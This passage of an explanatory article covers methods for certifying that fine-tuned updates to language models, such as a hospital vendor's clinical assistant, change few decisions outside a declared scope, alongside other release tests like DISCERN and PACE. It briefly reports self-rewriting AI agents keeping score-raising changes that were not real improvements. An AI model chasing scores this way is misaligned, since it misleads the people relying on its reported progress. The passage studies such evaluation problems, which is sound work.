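| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 → 2.5 |
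| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 → 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news rule | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 → 83.9 |

Accuracy scores did not show most of the damage that the medical and legal updates did outside their declared scope. Net accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7–13% of decisions switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The Qwen medical update raised accuracy outside its scope by 1.1 points, although it changed 9.9% of the decisions there.

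A release rule that checks only accuracy would therefore let such an update through. *TactiNavi* (2026), which describes an AI coach for a game, includes such a rule among several others, allowing correctness outside the declared scope to fall by no more than three points. The Qwen medical update would have met that condition easily.

The news rule reduced accuracy outside the scope by about 11 points. In the training data, science and technology was always option D and business was always option C, so the model partly learned to prefer C to D on any subject. Shuffling the options removed the accuracy loss, but leakage of 7.9% on Qwen and 11.4% on Llama remained. The vendor's notes could cause a similar problem. If most of the sample notes with psychiatric abbreviations came from patients without allergies, the model might learn to tick "no" more often for all patients.

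Declaring a wider scope wouldn't help much, because the subject of an update doesn't predict which other decisions will change. A language model that judged whether each question matched the scope did about as well as chance at predicting which out-of-scope decisions would change. Most changes were in decisions where the old model had been undecided. For the medical and legal updates, 50–60% of near-tied decisions changed, against under 1% of the most confident ones. A short trial run of the training predicted the changes well, but keeping leakage at 5% would have meant declaring 19–40% of all traffic in scope.

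### Training an update to stay in scope

The remedy is to penalise the model during training for moving away from its predecessor on other inputs. The developer collects ordinary prompts, with no correct answers attached, and minimises

task loss + β × average KL(old model ‖ new model)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Usama and Qadir call this anchoring. They didn't invent the penalty, but they found that it is what makes updates certifiable. Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely followed this distance on out-of-scope inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

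No adapter trained in the ordinary way for the medical, legal or news updates could pass even at a 5% tolerance. With anchoring, all six combinations in the table passed at 5% after 200 to 1,750 inputs, although the Llama medical update needed a stronger penalty than the table shows. Only the Qwen news rule passed at 2%. The results held up on almost 12,000 questions kept aside until the end.

The common alternatives were worse. For the news rule, running the adapter at a quarter of its strength cut leakage to 4.4% on Qwen and 7.5% on Llama, but also removed more than 45% of the intended change. Penalising changes on general chat text barely helped, because the prompts used for the penalty have to be in the format the model will receive in use.

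Anchoring also has drawbacks. In a larger test of the Qwen medical update, it reduced the gain in accuracy from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2, though it didn't reduce the gain on Llama. It also suppresses useful side effects, such as the 1.1-point improvement outside the medical scope. Retraining all of a model's weights took under three minutes without anchoring and over 20 minutes in the version that worked, which is still much less than four weeks in a laboratory.

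The method doesn't work for every model: on Mistral 7B, no update passed reliably at 5%. The results may also not carry over to the largest hosted models, since the biggest model in the study had 72 billion weights, and each update covered a single task with at most a few thousand examples. In three of the 12 certificates from a final round of tests, the researchers couldn't confirm that the update had achieved its purpose. An update that does nothing has no effects outside its scope, so a buyer should always ask for evidence of the intended gain as well.

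### Free text

The hospital bought the assistant mainly for its summaries, but the test works much less well on free text. The table compares types of output, from most to least constrained, for the two main models.

| Output | Changed by re-batching the unchanged model | Changed by ordinary updates | Changed by anchored updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred option | 0.7–0.9% | 9.5–30.5% | 1.6–5.2% |
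| Written answer to the same questions | 0.2–0.5% | 9.1–35.2% | 1.6–3.4% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Open-ended chat reply | 11–21% | 40–51% | 23–36% |

For the last two rows, another language model judged whether the substance had changed, and nobody checked its error rate against human judgement. In open-ended chat, re-batching the unchanged model altered the substance of 11% to 21% of replies, because a small rounding difference early in a long reply can change the rest of it. Neither the unchanged model nor any update could therefore pass with a limit of 5% or 10%.

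The vendor therefore can't certify that its summaries for surgical patients stayed the same. It could reduce each summary to a list of the allergies and medicines mentioned, and have software compare the old and new models' lists. Usama and Qadir suggest reducing replies to decisions in this way but haven't tested it. The vendor should first run the old model twice on the same notes. If 4% of the lists differ between those two runs, the vendor won't be able to certify a 2% tolerance for any update.

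### Another hospital's notes

If the vendor runs the test once on notes pooled from its customers and sends them all the certificate, the result holds for traffic like the pooled sample. It may not hold at a given hospital, because each one sees a different mix of patients.

Usama and Qadir give a bound for this. Let Q be the traffic in the test and P a particular buyer's traffic. Suppose no kind of out-of-scope input is more than w times as common in P as in Q. Then

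ℓ_P ≤ w·ℓ_Q

where ℓ is again the share of all inputs that change outside the scope. If the certificate puts ℓ at 2% for the pooled notes, and some types of note are five times as common at the hospital, the hospital can count only on 10%. If the hospital has a type of note that the sample lacked entirely, such as notes in another language, no finite w exists and the certificate doesn't cover that hospital at all.

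The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the leakage falls on the inputs that the buyer has more of. One experiment came close to this. Usama and Qadir trained the Qwen model, with anchoring, to adopt 400 altered facts and measured average leakage of only 5.3%. But the model changed 89.4% of its decisions on questions about the same kinds of fact for other subjects, which made up 3.6% of the traffic. For a buyer who asked only those questions, w would be about 28 and the bound would exceed 100%, and nearly nine in ten of the answers would have changed.

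The vendor can make its certificate more useful to others by testing important groups separately and dividing the error rate among them. Each hospital could then weight the resulting bounds by its own mix of notes. In an invented example, the vendor certifies leakage of at most 1% for surgical notes, 2% for general medical notes and 6% for psychiatric notes. A hospital whose out-of-scope notes are 45% surgical, 45% medical and 10% psychiatric gets a bound of about 2%. If 60% are psychiatric and the rest divide evenly, the bound is 4.2%. This still assumes that each type of note is similar across hospitals.

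The hospital could also run the test itself, since it requires only model calls and no marking. The hospital would need access to both versions for a few weeks, and the contract should provide for this. It should choose notes at random over that period, because one morning's notes may come from only a few wards.

### Other tests of an update

Declared scopes don't suit every update. When the provider replaces the hosted model, it declares no scope, and the hospital mainly wants to know whether the new model is worse.

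*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents DISCERN, a test of whether an update has raised a model's error rate by more than a set tolerance. If two models make the same decision on an input, they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. If that share is below the tolerance, the update passes without any marking. Otherwise, people mark only a sample of the disagreements. In trials with 785 pairs of old and new models, 56% of harmless updates passed with no marked answers. When marking was necessary, the median was 327 answers, compared with 2,906 for a test in which people marked inputs regardless of disagreement. A useful update can pass DISCERN once people have marked enough disagreements, but the test doesn't show whether the changes stayed in scope. The guarantees also exclude open-ended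 text that a judge has to score.

By the same reasoning, a 2% leakage certificate can allow a large rise in rare errors. The laboratory found omissions in 0.6% of summaries. Even if the vendor could certify 2% leakage for the lists of allergies and medicines, the omission rate outside the scope could rise to 2.6%, or 13 in 500. A much smaller tolerance would rule out such a rise, but the model's own variation would probably make that tolerance impossible to certify. For rare and dangerous errors, a person still has to look at the changed answers.

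An average score can hide a group that the update affected badly. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) address this in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* with a test that needs scored examples for each group, such as surgical and psychiatric patients. The new model replaces the old one only if there is good evidence that no group got worse by more than a set tolerance.

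Many release checks approve a model unless they detect harm, and with few examples they will rarely detect any. In one simulation with 32 groups of 512 examples, one group got worse by slightly more than the tolerance. The rule that approved the model unless it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a test that required evidence of safety released it in 2.6%. The stricter test often blocks good updates too. In experiments on real images of digits, it never had enough data to approve a new model.

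*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the same kind of betting as Usama and Qadir to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. It was tested on small AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. In one set of trials, when an agent kept every change that raised its score, 30–42% of the changes it kept were not real improvements. With PACE, it kept only the one real improvement.

| Test | What a pass establishes | Marked answers needed | Guarantee over many updates |
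|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Qadir | Few decisions changed outside the declared scope | None | Yes, but the allowed drift adds up |
| DISCERN | The new model's error rate is not higher by more than a tolerance | None if few decisions changed, otherwise some of the disagreements | Yes, with one error rate shared across all the tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | No listed group got worse by more than a tolerance | Scored examples for every group | No, one release at a time |
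| PACE | The new version is better than the old | Scored examples | No, one update at a time |
| Sun and colleagues | The new version meets a fixed limit on wrong approvals | Simulated cases with known answers | Yes |

The hospital can combine the first two. If the vendor's test finds nine changed allergy boxes among 910 notes outside the scope, a nurse can read those nine notes and check whether the new answers are better or worse.
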